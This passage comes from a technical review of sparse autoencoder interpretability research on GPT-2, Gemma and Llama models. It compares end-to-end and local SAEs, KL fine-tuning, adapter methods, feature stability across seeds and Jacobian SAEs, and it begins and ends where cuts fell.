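| Layer | Local | End-to-end | With downstream reconstruction | End-to-end time divided by local time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 1.9 |

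Training an end-to-end SAE is reportedly 2 to 3.5 times slower than training a local SAE. A local SAE only needs the model to run as far as the SAE's layer, while an end-to-end SAE also needs the later layers to run and a gradient to pass back through them. The slowdown is therefore greatest for early layers, such as layer 2, where nearly all of the model comes later. Adding downstream reconstruction takes only a few extra minutes because the end-to-end method already computes those later activations.

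Braun and colleagues tested whether a local SAE would catch up if given the extra compute that end-to-end training uses. At layer 6, they doubled the training data to 800,000 samples and, separately, enlarged the dictionary from 46,080 to 76,800 entries. Neither change noticeably improved the local SAE's trade-off between L0 and loss. At the speed in the table, training a local SAE on 800,000 samples would take about nine and a half hours, not much less than the end-to-end time, so the test is close to fair. The plain end-to-end SAE was still improving at 800,000 samples.

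Besides more computing power, a better architecture could strengthen the baseline. The local SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct GPT-2 small's activations better at the same L0. A TopK baseline might therefore have narrowed the gap between local and end-to-end SAEs. It probably would not have closed it, since Karvonen found in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) that a short period of KL training substantially reduces the loss increase of TopK SAEs too.

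### Can people still read the features?

Fewer features would not help if each one became harder to understand, so Braun and colleagues checked for this with an automated score. They adapted it from a method that Bills and colleagues developed in 2023 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. In the original method, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it, GPT-4 reads passages where a neuron is active and writes a short explanation. It then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

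For the SAE features, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation from the five passages that activated the feature most strongly. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then predicted the activations on 20 passages, sampled at random from those with high activations. Braun and colleagues scored about 200 random features from each SAE. The table gives the average score with downstream reconstruction minus the average local score, so a positive number favours the end-to-end method:

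| Held about equal | Layer | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| L0 | 6 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| L0 | 10 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Loss increase | 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Loss increase | 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Loss increase | 10 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

At equal L0 there is no detectable difference. At equal loss, the features trained with downstream reconstruction score higher at layer 2 (p = 0.0053) and layer 6 (p = 0.0005), but not clearly at layer 10. The appendix gives slightly different p-values, 0.0057 and 0.00044. Both results would remain significant after correcting for six comparisons.

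Both comparisons at layer 6 use the same end-to-end SAE. Only the local SAE changes, from λ = 4 to λ = 6, and this removes the whole difference of 0.10. So a local SAE can apparently have features as readable as the end-to-end SAE's if it is sparse enough, but its loss increase is then 0.228 instead of 0.144. The benefit of the end-to-end method is that it avoids this extra loss increase.

These scores cover only the version with downstream reconstruction. Braun and colleagues say in their abstract that end-to-end SAEs are no less interpretable, but they don't compare scores for the plain version, which has the lowest L0 at layer 6.

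The interpretability score warrants some caution, and the May 2024 paper itself calls it an imperfect metric. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the original GPT-4 explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. It examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4's own assessment rated as well explained. Even for these, when the explanation predicted that a neuron would be active, it was right only 64% of the time. Testing on passages with high activations also shows little about what a feature means when it is weakly active. A noisy score can still be used to compare two SAEs if the noise affects both equally, so "no large loss of readability" seems a safe conclusion. But a difference of 0.10 does not measure how much easier a person would find the features to understand.

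### A test on subject-verb agreement

The conference version of the paper adds an experiment that tests whether the SAEs preserve the information the model uses for one specific skill, choosing the correct verb form. Following the analysis of Marks and colleagues, Braun and colleagues took 1,000 examples of each of four sentence types, such as "The parents are" and "The athletes that the managers like do", from a 2021 dataset by Finlayson and colleagues. They replaced the activation with each SAE's copy, measured the model's preference for the correct verb form, and scored it with the faithfulness formula of Marks and colleagues. On this scale, 0% is the model without its residual stream and 100% is the ideal. A score above 100% means that the copy makes the model more confident than the original activation does.

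Braun and colleagues found no clear pattern and call the results inconclusive. At layer 10, the local SAE fell to 68.6% on one sentence type. At layer 6, the SAE with downstream reconstruction fell to 79.2% on another, while the local SAE at a similar L0 reached 93.2%. For the SAEs matched on L0, the average distance from 100% over all four sentence types and three layers is 3.6 percentage points for the plain end-to-end SAEs, 7.0 for those with downstream reconstruction and 8.5 for the local SAEs. This is at most weak evidence that the plain version does better, because there is only one SAE of each type per layer and the scores vary so much between sentence types.

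They also measured how many features the task needs. They ranked the features at layer 6 by their effect on the verb preference, kept the top few and set the others to their average values. The plain end-to-end SAE needed comparatively few features to recover most of the preference. The SAE with downstream reconstruction had a smaller dictionary and more faithful later activations than the local SAE, but it needed about as many features on this task, so an analyst would not have noticeably fewer to read.

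## What end-to-end features say about the original computation and its interactions

A plain end-to-end SAE can leave the model's output unchanged while changing what the later layers compute. When it does, the edges from its features to later features describe the altered model, so having few edges would not help an analyst understand the original.

### Errors in the later layers

Braun and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing the activations at each later layer with and without the SAE, using the three layer 6 SAEs with similar loss increases. The plain end-to-end SAE caused a much larger squared error at every later layer than the local SAE did. The end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction caused almost the same errors in later layers as the local SAE, although it still reconstructed layer 6 less accurately. Layers 2 and 10 showed the same pattern.

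Some of the error comes from the copies being too short. This table gives the average length of the copy divided by the length of the original activation, leaving out the first position in each text, where GPT-2's activations are abnormally large:

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | With downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

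The model still works with these shortened reconstructions because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block uses it. A block can therefore compute its usual result from a shortened vector. But it adds that result to a vector only 0.31 times as long as the original, so the result has about three times its usual weight relative to what was already in the stream. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs did much better, but the differences between the three types of SAE remained.

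They conclude that the activations take a different path through the network. That may be right, but squared error can't establish it. If the SAE drops a direction that the network doesn't use, the loss adds to the error at every later layer, even if each block computes exactly what it did before. Comparing what each block *adds* to the residual stream, with and without the SAE, would be a better test of whether the computation has changed.

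### Different features from different random seeds

Braun and colleagues also compared feature directions between dictionaries. They matched each feature in one dictionary to the most similar feature in another by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two local SAEs trained with different random seeds learned similar features, and so did two SAEs with downstream reconstruction. Two plain end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features, although their L0 and loss increase were nearly the same. The plain end-to-end features also had little in common with the local SAE's. The features learned with downstream reconstruction were closer to the local ones on average, but a distinct group of them had no close match among the local features.

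If two equally good SAEs trained from different seeds give different features, those features are hard to interpret as parts of the model, because the model is frozen and computes the same thing whichever seed is used. The edges between features also differ, so an analyst who retrained the SAE would have to redo the interpretation.

Idle directions could account for some of the disagreement. The plain end-to-end loss barely depends on the part of a feature's direction that later layers don't use, so training may leave that part close to its random starting value. If it makes up half of the squared length, two features that match exactly in the part later layers use will have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Downstream reconstruction would remove much of this freedom, because it also penalises errors along idle directions. But idle directions are probably not the whole explanation. An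 informal replication compared the sets of tokens on which features activate, instead of their directions, and the plain end-to-end SAEs again agreed much less across seeds than the other types.

Local SAEs are not always consistent either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed for the starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Braun and colleagues used the more stable kind on a much smaller model, so their finding that local features are consistent across seeds may not hold for the SAEs that most people train now.

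Which features change between seeds also matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In an artificial example where they knew the true features, SAEs could recover the same low-dimensional subspace each time but divide it into different individual features. If plain end-to-end SAEs behave like this, the differences between seeds are less serious than they look, though a diagram of edges between individual features would still change from seed to seed.

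### Is there less feature splitting?

Split features tend to point in similar directions, so Braun and colleagues also compared each feature with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. At layer 6, the average similarity in the local SAE was 0.166 higher than in the plain end-to-end SAE (95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.168) and 0.04 higher than in the end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction (0.037 to 0.043). They take this as a sign that local training splits features more.

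The larger gap is harder to interpret. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so random idle components would lower the similarity between neighbours even if the SAE had split its features just as much. This objection applies less to the gap of 0.04, but that gap is small. Within each type of SAE, dictionaries with fewer alive features also had more similar neighbours, which is the opposite of what we would expect if splitting produced the extra features. Braun and colleagues suggest that similarity depends more on L0 or the loss increase than on dictionary size.

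They also looked at the features themselves. They drew a map that places similar directions close together, picked out some regions, many of them dominated by one type of SAE, and described what was in them. These are the numbers of layer 6 features in some of those regions:

| What most of the features respond to or predict | Local | With downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| "by" and "from" | 31 | 20 |
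| "at" | 19 | 11 |
| Words that open a sentence, such as "However" (two regions) | 75 | 22 |
| Positions late in the text | 91 | 18 |
| The marker between documents | 2 | 48 |

The local SAE has 31 features for "by", with separate ones for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". The end-to-end SAE has 20, each covering a broad range of contexts. This gap in counts is weak evidence of splitting, because the end-to-end SAE has only 58% as many alive features overall (15,000 against 26,000), and one would expect roughly the same gap from that alone. The difference for sentence openings is larger. A later feature that depends on the start of a new sentence could need edges from 75 local features but only 22 end-to-end ones. For the document marker, the end-to-end SAE does nearly all the splitting.

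### A direction that the model mostly ignores

The best evidence that a local SAE uses features to represent something useless comes from layer 10. One region of that layer's map contained 593 local features and only 2 from the SAE with downstream reconstruction. The local features had no obvious common meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the direction along which the model's activations vary most.

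That direction is almost exactly the one that separates the first position of a text from the rest. The SAE with downstream reconstruction reconstructed activations along it accurately at the first position, where the original and reconstructed values had a correlation of 0.996, but poorly at other positions, where the correlation was 0.262. The local SAE preserved the direction much better at the other positions.

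To test whether the model's output depends on this information, Braun and colleagues replaced the value at every position after the first with a value from another text. The resulting KL divergence at the output was only 0.01, less than for any of the 29 directions with the next-largest variance. So this is close to a real example of an idle direction, at least after the first position.

The saving is modest. The 593 features are about 2% of the local SAE's 33,000 alive features, and they account for about 7% of the difference between that total and the alternative's 25,000. They could still waste an analyst's time. If a local SAE at the next layer also represents this direction, the edges between the two sets of features will be real dependences with almost no influence on the model's predictions.

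### Goodhart's law and outside tests

Braun and colleagues answer the Goodhart objection by saying that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible. They are right, but performance alone can't determine which set of features best describes the model, because the results across seeds show that quite different sets can account for the output about equally well. It therefore helps to test the features on a task none of the SAEs were trained for, and two groups did this with the SAEs Apollo Research released.

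Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested how much each kind of feature affects the model's output. They took an activation at layer 6 and added a vector of a chosen length in the direction of a randomly selected feature that was inactive in that text. They then measured the KL divergence at the output, averaged over about two million tokens. If end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most to the model's computation, its features should have the largest effects.

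All three types of feature moved the output more than random directions did, but at an L0 of about 30, plain end-to-end features had the smallest effect. With short added vectors, local features had more effect than those trained with downstream reconstruction, and the gap shrank as the vectors got longer. Lee and Heimersheim point out that comparing at equal L0 may not be fair, because the end-to-end SAEs then preserve more of the model's performance. Their tentative explanation for the result is that plain end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones the model is not very sensitive to. This fits the idea of random idle components. If half of a feature's squared length is idle, only about 71% of the length of a vector added along it lies in directions the model uses.

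Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, asked whether SAE features separate two related facts, the country a city is in and its continent. They trained a mask that selects some features as "country" features. They then ran the model on a prompt about one city, such as Paris, with those features set to their values for another, such as Tokyo. The model should now name Japan as the country but still name Europe as the continent. The score is the average accuracy on the two questions:

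| What they swapped | Before layer 2 | Before layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons (coordinates of the residual stream) | 71 | 73 |
| Directions learned for this task from labelled examples | 94 | 94 |
| TopK SAE from OpenAI | 73 | 70 |
| Conventional SAE (Bloom) | 43 | 64 |
| End-to-end SAE | 54 | 44 |
| End-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction | 59 | 44 |

Swapping the continent and keeping the country gave similar scores. Both end-to-end SAEs did worse than the raw coordinates, which need no SAE. They did better than the conventional SAE at the earlier layer and worse at the later one. Chaudhary and Geiger did not test Apollo's own local SAEs, so these results don't show that end-to-end training made the features worse. The test also used only 40 cities.

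Inserting each SAE's copy without swapping anything gave a more worrying result. With the downstream-reconstruction SAE inserted before layer 2, the model could answer almost none of the questions about cities (1% and 0% on the two sets of prompts). Yet the two SAEs of this type that Braun and colleagues list for layer 2 raised the average loss by only 0.015 and 0.039. A model can evidently lose particular knowledge even when its average loss on web text stays low. With the SAE inserted before layer 6, the model kept 84% and 76% of its answers, comparable to the results with the conventional SAE, although the end-to-end copy had a much larger reconstruction error. Chaudhary and Geiger call this weak evidence that the end-to-end objective helps preserve what the model can do.

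### From active features to interactions

If the features are good enough to use, an analyst may want to trace the edges between SAEs at two neighbouring layers. The maximum number of interacting pairs at one position is the product of the two SAEs' L0 values. With the L0 values from layer 6, that maximum is about 4,800 for local SAEs, 1,350 for end-to-end SAEs with downstream reconstruction, and 760 for plain end-to-end SAEs. The plain end-to-end SAE's L0 is about 40% of the local one's, so its maximum is only 16% as high. An attention block lies between any two of these SAEs, so features at earlier positions can also affect those at the current one, and the maximum for each type is a hundred times as high at the hundredth token of a text.

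The actual number of interactions could be far below the ceiling and does not necessarily fall in proportion to it. If 16% of the local SAE's 4,800 pairs interact, it has as many edges as the plain end-to-end SAE would have if all of its pairs interacted. For the SAE with downstream reconstruction, the equivalent figure is 28%. Determining which type has fewer edges requires knowing what fraction of the pairs interact in each.

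A description with fewer features may well have denser interactions between them. For example, one pair of SAEs might describe a token with six features on each side, where each output feature depends on a single input feature. That makes 6 edges out of a possible 36. Another pair could describe the same token with half as many features, three on each side, but have more edges, because each output feature depends on all three inputs. That makes 9 edges out of a possible 9.

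Nothing in end-to-end training discourages this. Even the downstream reconstruction term compares whole activation vectors at later layers, not the features a second SAE would find in them, so training could not adapt the features at layer 6 to those at layer 10, or the reverse.

Using two plain end-to-end SAEs together creates a further problem. The first changes the activations at later layers considerably, so a second SAE trained on the original activations would receive inputs unlike its training data. An edge measured between them might then reflect the second SAE's response to unfamiliar inputs. Downstream reconstruction should reduce this problem, and that seems to me a better reason to prefer it than the small differences in L0.

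### Measuring effects instead of features

Researchers at Anthropic had already suggested that features should be sparse in what they do as well as in when they are active. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), from April of that year, Olah, Templeton and colleagues describe a feature as a representation when seen from the input and as an action when seen from the output. They proposed adding two terms to the usual SAE loss:

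L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i| + α Σ|f_i · ∂ℓ/∂f_i| + β |(x − x̂) · ∂ℓ/∂x|

Here ℓ is the language model's own loss. A feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of ℓ estimates how much the feature contributes to that loss, so the α term favours using few features that matter to the prediction. The β term penalises reconstruction errors that matter to the prediction. They tried this briefly on a one-layer transformer and found that the features looked about as good as ordinary ones, but did not regard the trial as decisive. The new terms concern each feature's effect on the model's loss, so they don't limit how many later features each one affects.

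In June 2024, Gao and colleagues turned the same idea into a measurement. They worked with TopK SAEs trained on reconstruction at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. At a given token, they removed one active feature and recorded how much the model's score for every vocabulary entry changed, at that position and later ones, over 16 positions in all. They subtracted the median change at each position, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities as they were. With all the remaining changes in one long list v, they computed

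effective number affected = (Σ|v_i|)² / Σ v_i²

If m entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change, this equals m. Dividing it by the length of the list gives a fraction, and a smaller fraction means a sparser effect.

Removing an SAE feature affected an effective 10–14% of GPT-2's vocabulary at each position. Removing a single coordinate of the residual stream affected 60%, close to the 64% expected from random numbers. SAE features therefore have much more specific effects than raw coordinates. But the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so removing a feature still affects an effective 5,000 to 7,000 of them at each position, far too many to read one by one.

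SAEs with more active features per token (a higher L0) had features with sparser effects, up to the largest setting of 512, where the trend reversed. Using a different measure, Lee and Heimersheim similarly found that features from SAEs with a lower L0 changed the output more. Neither result is about edges, but both suggest that each feature has more effect when an SAE uses fewer features per token. If so, lowering L0 would reduce the number of interactions by less than it reduces the maximum possible number.

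This measure relates a feature directly to the model's output, so it needs only one SAE and is easy to apply. But it leaves out the computation in between, which an analyst would have to read. For example, two features could change the same few vocabulary scores, one through a single later feature and the other through fifty.

No one appears to have published a count of the edges between two end-to-end SAEs. Bushnaq and colleagues' edge-deletion test would be suitable, but they applied it only to their own coordinates and PCA. The SCALAR benchmark later applied edge removal to SAEs.

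## Cheaper ways to train on downstream loss, 2024 to 2025

End-to-end training runs the language model at every step, which takes so much computation that most researchers kept training on reconstruction error. For anyone training many SAEs, the relative increase in computation is larger than the slowdown that Braun and colleagues measured, because ordinary training can reuse the same activations for several SAEs. Karvonen estimates that training six SAEs end to end at a middle layer can require 48 times as much language model computation as ordinary training. The second forward pass and the backward pass account for a factor of 4, running the model to its last layer for a factor of 2, and computing activations separately for each SAE for a factor of 6.

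Between November 2024 and March 2025, three papers looked for a similar gain at a lower price.

### Using gradients to choose the active features

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the training loss unchanged but changed which features stay active. They had found that the size of a change to an activation poorly predicts its effect on the model's loss. The effect can vary by three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. The gradient of the loss predicts the effect better, especially for small changes.

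An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the k features with the largest activations z_i. Their gradient SAE keeps the k features with the largest values of

z_i (1 + β |d_i · ∇ℓ|)

where d_i is the feature's direction, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation, and β is 100,000. The product of z_i and |d_i · ∇ℓ| is essentially the same estimate of a feature's effect on the loss as in the Anthropic proposal of April 2024. In the features they sampled at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, |d_i · ∇ℓ| averaged between 0.00002 and 0.00003, so a typical feature's score is about 3.5 times its activation. A feature with an activation of 10 along an idle direction scores 10, and loses its place to a typical feature with an activation of 4, which scores 14. The features that survive keep their ordinary activations, and the SAE trains on reconstruction error as before.

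After training on about 14 million tokens, the gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and increased the loss slightly less at the same L0. Their features were better for steering. Adding a gradient SAE feature's direction to an activation raised the probability of the tokens associated with that feature, on average, over five times as much as adding a TopK feature's direction did. Three human raters found gradient SAE and TopK features similarly interpretable, and features from an end-to-end TopK SAE slightly less interpretable.

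The method uses ∇ℓ to choose features for an activation, and ∇ℓ depends on the token that actually came next. An ordinary SAE doesn't have this information, which may explain part of the small advantage in loss. An analyst also needs a backward pass through the model to encode an activation, even after training.

Olmo and colleagues' comparison is also a small replication of end-to-end training, and it agrees with the less favorable part of the May 2024 results. At an L0 of 32, 57% of the TopK features were alive, compared with 66% for the gradient SAE and 71% for the end-to-end SAE. They count a feature as dead after only five batches without activity. For dictionaries of equal size, the maximum number of possible pairs of live features across the dataset is about a third higher for gradient SAEs than for TopK, and 55% higher for end-to-end SAEs.

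### Adapting the model to a finished SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the SAE and trained the model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune large models cheaply. Each weight matrix W stays fixed and gets an addition made of two thin matrices:

h = Wx + ABx

Training updates only A and B, which can change the output along only a few directions (64 in some of these experiments). The loss is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE.

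The adapters were tested on SAEs that Google had released for Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are much larger than GPT-2 small. After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters removed 30–55% of the increase in cross-entropy loss caused by the SAEs, and they helped more on the larger models. An adapter on only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers.

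For a comparison of training time, Chen and colleagues trained their own SAEs with k = 64. The table gives the hours each method needed to reach a given cross-entropy loss, with a dash where it never got there:

| Model | Loss | TopK with adapters | TopK alone | End-to-end TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 | 59 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 | – | 243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 | – | 96 |
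| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 | – | 156 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | – | – | 213 |

The end-to-end SAE beat the ordinary one on both models, so the advantage that Braun and colleagues found does not depend on a weak ReLU baseline or a very small model. It also reached the lowest loss on Llama. Chen and colleagues did not tune its learning rate, and it was still improving when they stopped training after more than a week, so the speedups reported for the adapters are probably somewhat overstated.

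They also ran SAEBench, a set of tests of whether SAE features are useful. One test, modelled on the kind of professor-and-nurse experiment that Marks and colleagues ran, measures how much of its accuracy a classifier regains after features tied to a misleading cue are removed. The best score rose from 0.448 to 0.526, but nearly all of that improvement came from the setting that removes 100 features. At the other six settings, the scores differed by less than 0.02. Scores improved at every setting on a test of whether removing one class's features harms only that class's classifier. Automated interpretability scores hardly changed (0.832 before, 0.830 after).

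As with codebook features, anyone who uses this method is studying a modified model. The modification seems mild, because the adapted Gemma models score about as well as the originals on general benchmarks. With the SAE inserted, the later activations are also slightly closer to the original ones than they were before adaptation. So KL training did not make the model compute its output in a different way here, unlike in plain end-to-end SAEs, where it apparently did.

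### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen's method keeps the model fixed and changes only the end of the SAE's training. The SAE trains on reconstruction error as usual, and for the last 25 million tokens the loss becomes

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

with α set on each batch to the reconstruction error divided by the KL divergence. Training treats α as a constant when it computes gradients, since otherwise α times KL would just be the reconstruction error again. The two terms then always have the same size, and their average matches the old loss, so a sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training keeps roughly its intended strength. Without this, someone would have to find the right weight by hand, because the ratio of the two losses varied from 50 to 1,000 between models and layers.

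This fine-tune reduced the increase in cross-entropy loss by 20–50%. To compare it with end-to-end training, Karvonen trained SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens. At k = 40, 80 and 160, the fine-tune did as well as or better than training on the combined loss from the start, and took about half the time. At k = 20 it did worse and had not fully converged. At k = 160, even an SAE trained on reconstruction alone did about as well as the end-to-end one.

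"End-to-end" means something slightly different here because Karvonen's loss includes reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, which neither of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end losses does. The result therefore doesn't show that a short fine-tune can replace training with those losses. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave practically the same validation loss but much worse reconstruction.

The SAEBench scores were mixed. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs got better at separating related facts and at having single features that match known concepts, but worse on the misleading-cue test. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and some were in the opposite direction. The SAEs trained on the combined loss from the start scored notably lower than the others on several tests, although their cross-entropy was similar. Karvonen suspects that unshuffled text is part of the cause, because end-to-end training has to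 process whole passages, so each batch contains many related activations. Increasing the batch size from 2 passages to 32 made little difference in a fine-tuning experiment, which is some evidence against this.

### Does fine-tuning find different features?

As far as anyone can tell, the cheaper methods mostly don't change the features. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments on Google's SAEs, in which the adapters sit only in layers after the SAE. Every feature keeps its direction, and on every token the same features are active at the same strengths as without the adapters. Any gains from the adapters therefore don't come from changes to the features.

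Karvonen found that a small linear correction to the SAE's output, which leaves the features unchanged, gave about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning the whole SAE. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights gave more than half. The adapter can shift thousands of feature directions, but only by mixtures of the same two vectors, so it has little room to give individual features new meanings. Combining these corrections with a full fine-tune gave almost no further benefit, which suggests that they all repair the same error. In three of the four SAEs whose weights Karvonen compared before and after fine-tuning, the decoder changed more than the encoder, so fine-tuning changed what features add to the output more than it changed which inputs activate them.

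In the example of the idle and deciding directions, this error could come from an SAE that has a feature for the deciding direction but copies its value at half strength, as +0.5 or −0.5. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9, a KL divergence of about 0.07. Doubling the copy along that one direction removes the error. But if the SAE has no feature for the deciding direction, the KL divergence is 0.368 and no later correction can help, because the later layers receive only the copy.

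For moderate k, correcting a local SAE gives about the same loss as training on the combined loss from the start. So the extra loss of a local SAE comes at least partly from slight errors in its reconstructions rather than from missing features. This weakens Braun and colleagues' inference from the gap in loss that local SAEs don't learn the most useful features first.

I don't think this refutes them, though. These corrections leave about half or more of the loss increase, and missing features may account for some of what remains. Karvonen's fine-tune fell short only at k = 20, where the SAE can use the fewest features at once and its choice of features should matter most (though it may have needed more training). The corrections also don't affect the evidence from layer 10 of GPT-2 about the direction that the model mostly ignores. A frozen SAE still has all its useless features, which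 an analyst still has to read.

The lower benchmark scores of Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs suggest that training from scratch finds different features. Karvonen raises the possibility that these features are more faithful to the model and just harder to interpret with current tests. Nobody has shown whether this is true, and comparing their losses doesn't help because both kinds of SAE reach about the same value.

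### KL training since then

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They applied the short fine-tune to a "select few" of these dictionaries, using Karvonen's loss with an adjustable weight on the KL term. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applied the same fine-tune to transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, and reports that it can improve the model's performance with the transcoder inserted.

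*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a fine-tuning experiment that shows why KL divergence is a safer target than cross-entropy. Its SAE, trained on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, encodes each token at whichever layer matters most to the prediction. Inserting the SAE's reconstructions lowered the cross-entropy by 0.20, so the model predicted text better than the original did, but the KL divergence was 495, against 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE (presumably summed over many tokens). For someone who wants to explain the original model, the lower cross-entropy is a departure from what that model does, though Zeng and colleagues regard it as a strength of their method. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder with a KL term, which reduced the divergence to 98 and raised the cross-entropy to 0.07 above the original model's. Exactly the same features were active before and after,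 so the change came from the decoder alone.

### Still no count of interactions

None of the three papers from 2024 and 2025 measured interactions between features. Karvonen expects smaller errors to help circuit analysis, because less of the effect would pass through error nodes, but did no circuit-level tests. Fine-tuning a TopK SAE doesn't change k, so the limit of k × k interacting pairs on a token stays the same. An analyst could instead use the improvement to reduce k at the same loss, but fine-tuning did worst relative to end-to-end training at the smallest k.

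Chen and colleagues inserted several SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, which is necessary for reading the edges between SAEs without error nodes. Normally the SAEs' errors compound until the model is useless. Adapters reduced the cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs, and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. But the adapters change the layers between the SAEs, and the edges are supposed to describe the computation in those layers. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to show that the circuits are more faithful.

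In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) traced interactions in dictionaries trained on KL divergence from the start. To study how training for reasoning had changed a model with 7 billion parameters, they kept the base model's MLPs and trained a transcoder at each of the 28 layers to supply the difference. The loss combines KL divergence at the output, activation errors at every layer, a sparsity penalty and a "bridging" term. The bridging term runs the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other, and penalises the resulting KL divergence, so that each transcoder has to work with the real layers as well as with the other transcoders. Without this term, the activation errors stayed low, but the KL divergence in these mixed models rose substantially.

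They then used graphs of feature interactions to trace why the reasoning model writes words such as "wait", and identified about 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing those features shortened responses by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The graphs start with few candidate edges because, in one of the main dictionaries, only 1.4 features per layer are active on an average token. This sparsity comes largely from modelling only the difference between two models, a much smaller task than modelling a whole MLP. Hu and colleagues compared the errors left by training with and without the bridging term, but not the number of edges, so their results don't show whether training on KL makes interactions sparser.

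## Penalising the Jacobian: the method of February 2025

Training on the model's output does not favour SAE features with few edges between them, so Farnik and colleagues add a penalty on those edges to the loss. They compare an output feature to a function in a computer program, which is easy to reason about if it takes five arguments and nearly impossible if it takes 32,000. The post that announced the paper, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, argues in a part labelled as speculation that interpretability will almost certainly fail unless researchers can find a sparsely connected description of language models.

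A Jacobian SAE (JSAE) is a pair of TopK SAEs, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output, trained together with a penalty on the dependences between their features. (*Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses Jacobians in a different way and calls JSAEs unrelated.)

### The function between the two sets of features

Call the MLP's input x and its output y. The first SAE encodes x into feature activations s_x and decodes them into a copy x̂. The second encodes y into s_y and decodes them into ŷ. Each keeps k features per token. To get from the input features to the output features, Farnik and colleagues define a function f_s with four steps:

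1. Keep the k largest entries of s_x and set the rest to zero.
2. Decode the result into x̂.
3. Run the MLP on x̂.
4. Encode the MLP's output with the second SAE, which again keeps the k largest activations.

The first step seems pointless, because s_x has only k non-zero entries to begin with. It matters only for the derivatives.

The Jacobian of f_s is the table of its partial derivatives:

J_ij = ∂s_y,i / ∂s_x,j

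Row i belongs to an output feature and column j to an input feature. If J_ij is 0.3, raising input feature j by 0.1 raises output feature i by about 0.03. If J_ij is zero, a small change to the input feature does not affect the output feature, and the pair has no edge on that token.

The table differs from token to token because an MLP is nonlinear. The earlier example had a feature for French, a feature for questions and an output feature that makes *pourquoi* more likely. Suppose one neuron adds the two input features, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU, and the output feature copies the neuron. On a French question, both input features equal 1, the neuron's value is 0.5, and the output feature's derivative with respect to each input feature is 1. On a French statement, the ReLU's input is −0.5, so the neuron's value and the derivative with respect to French are both 0.

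On the French question, the Jacobian distinguishes this mechanism from one that uses only the French feature, which would give derivatives of 1 and 0. But an MLP that added the two features without a threshold would also give 1 and 1. So the Jacobian on one token shows which features the output depends on, but not how the MLP combines them. To distinguish the threshold from the simple sum, an analyst would also have to look at French statements, where the sum still has a derivative of 1.

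### The loss

For each token, the loss is

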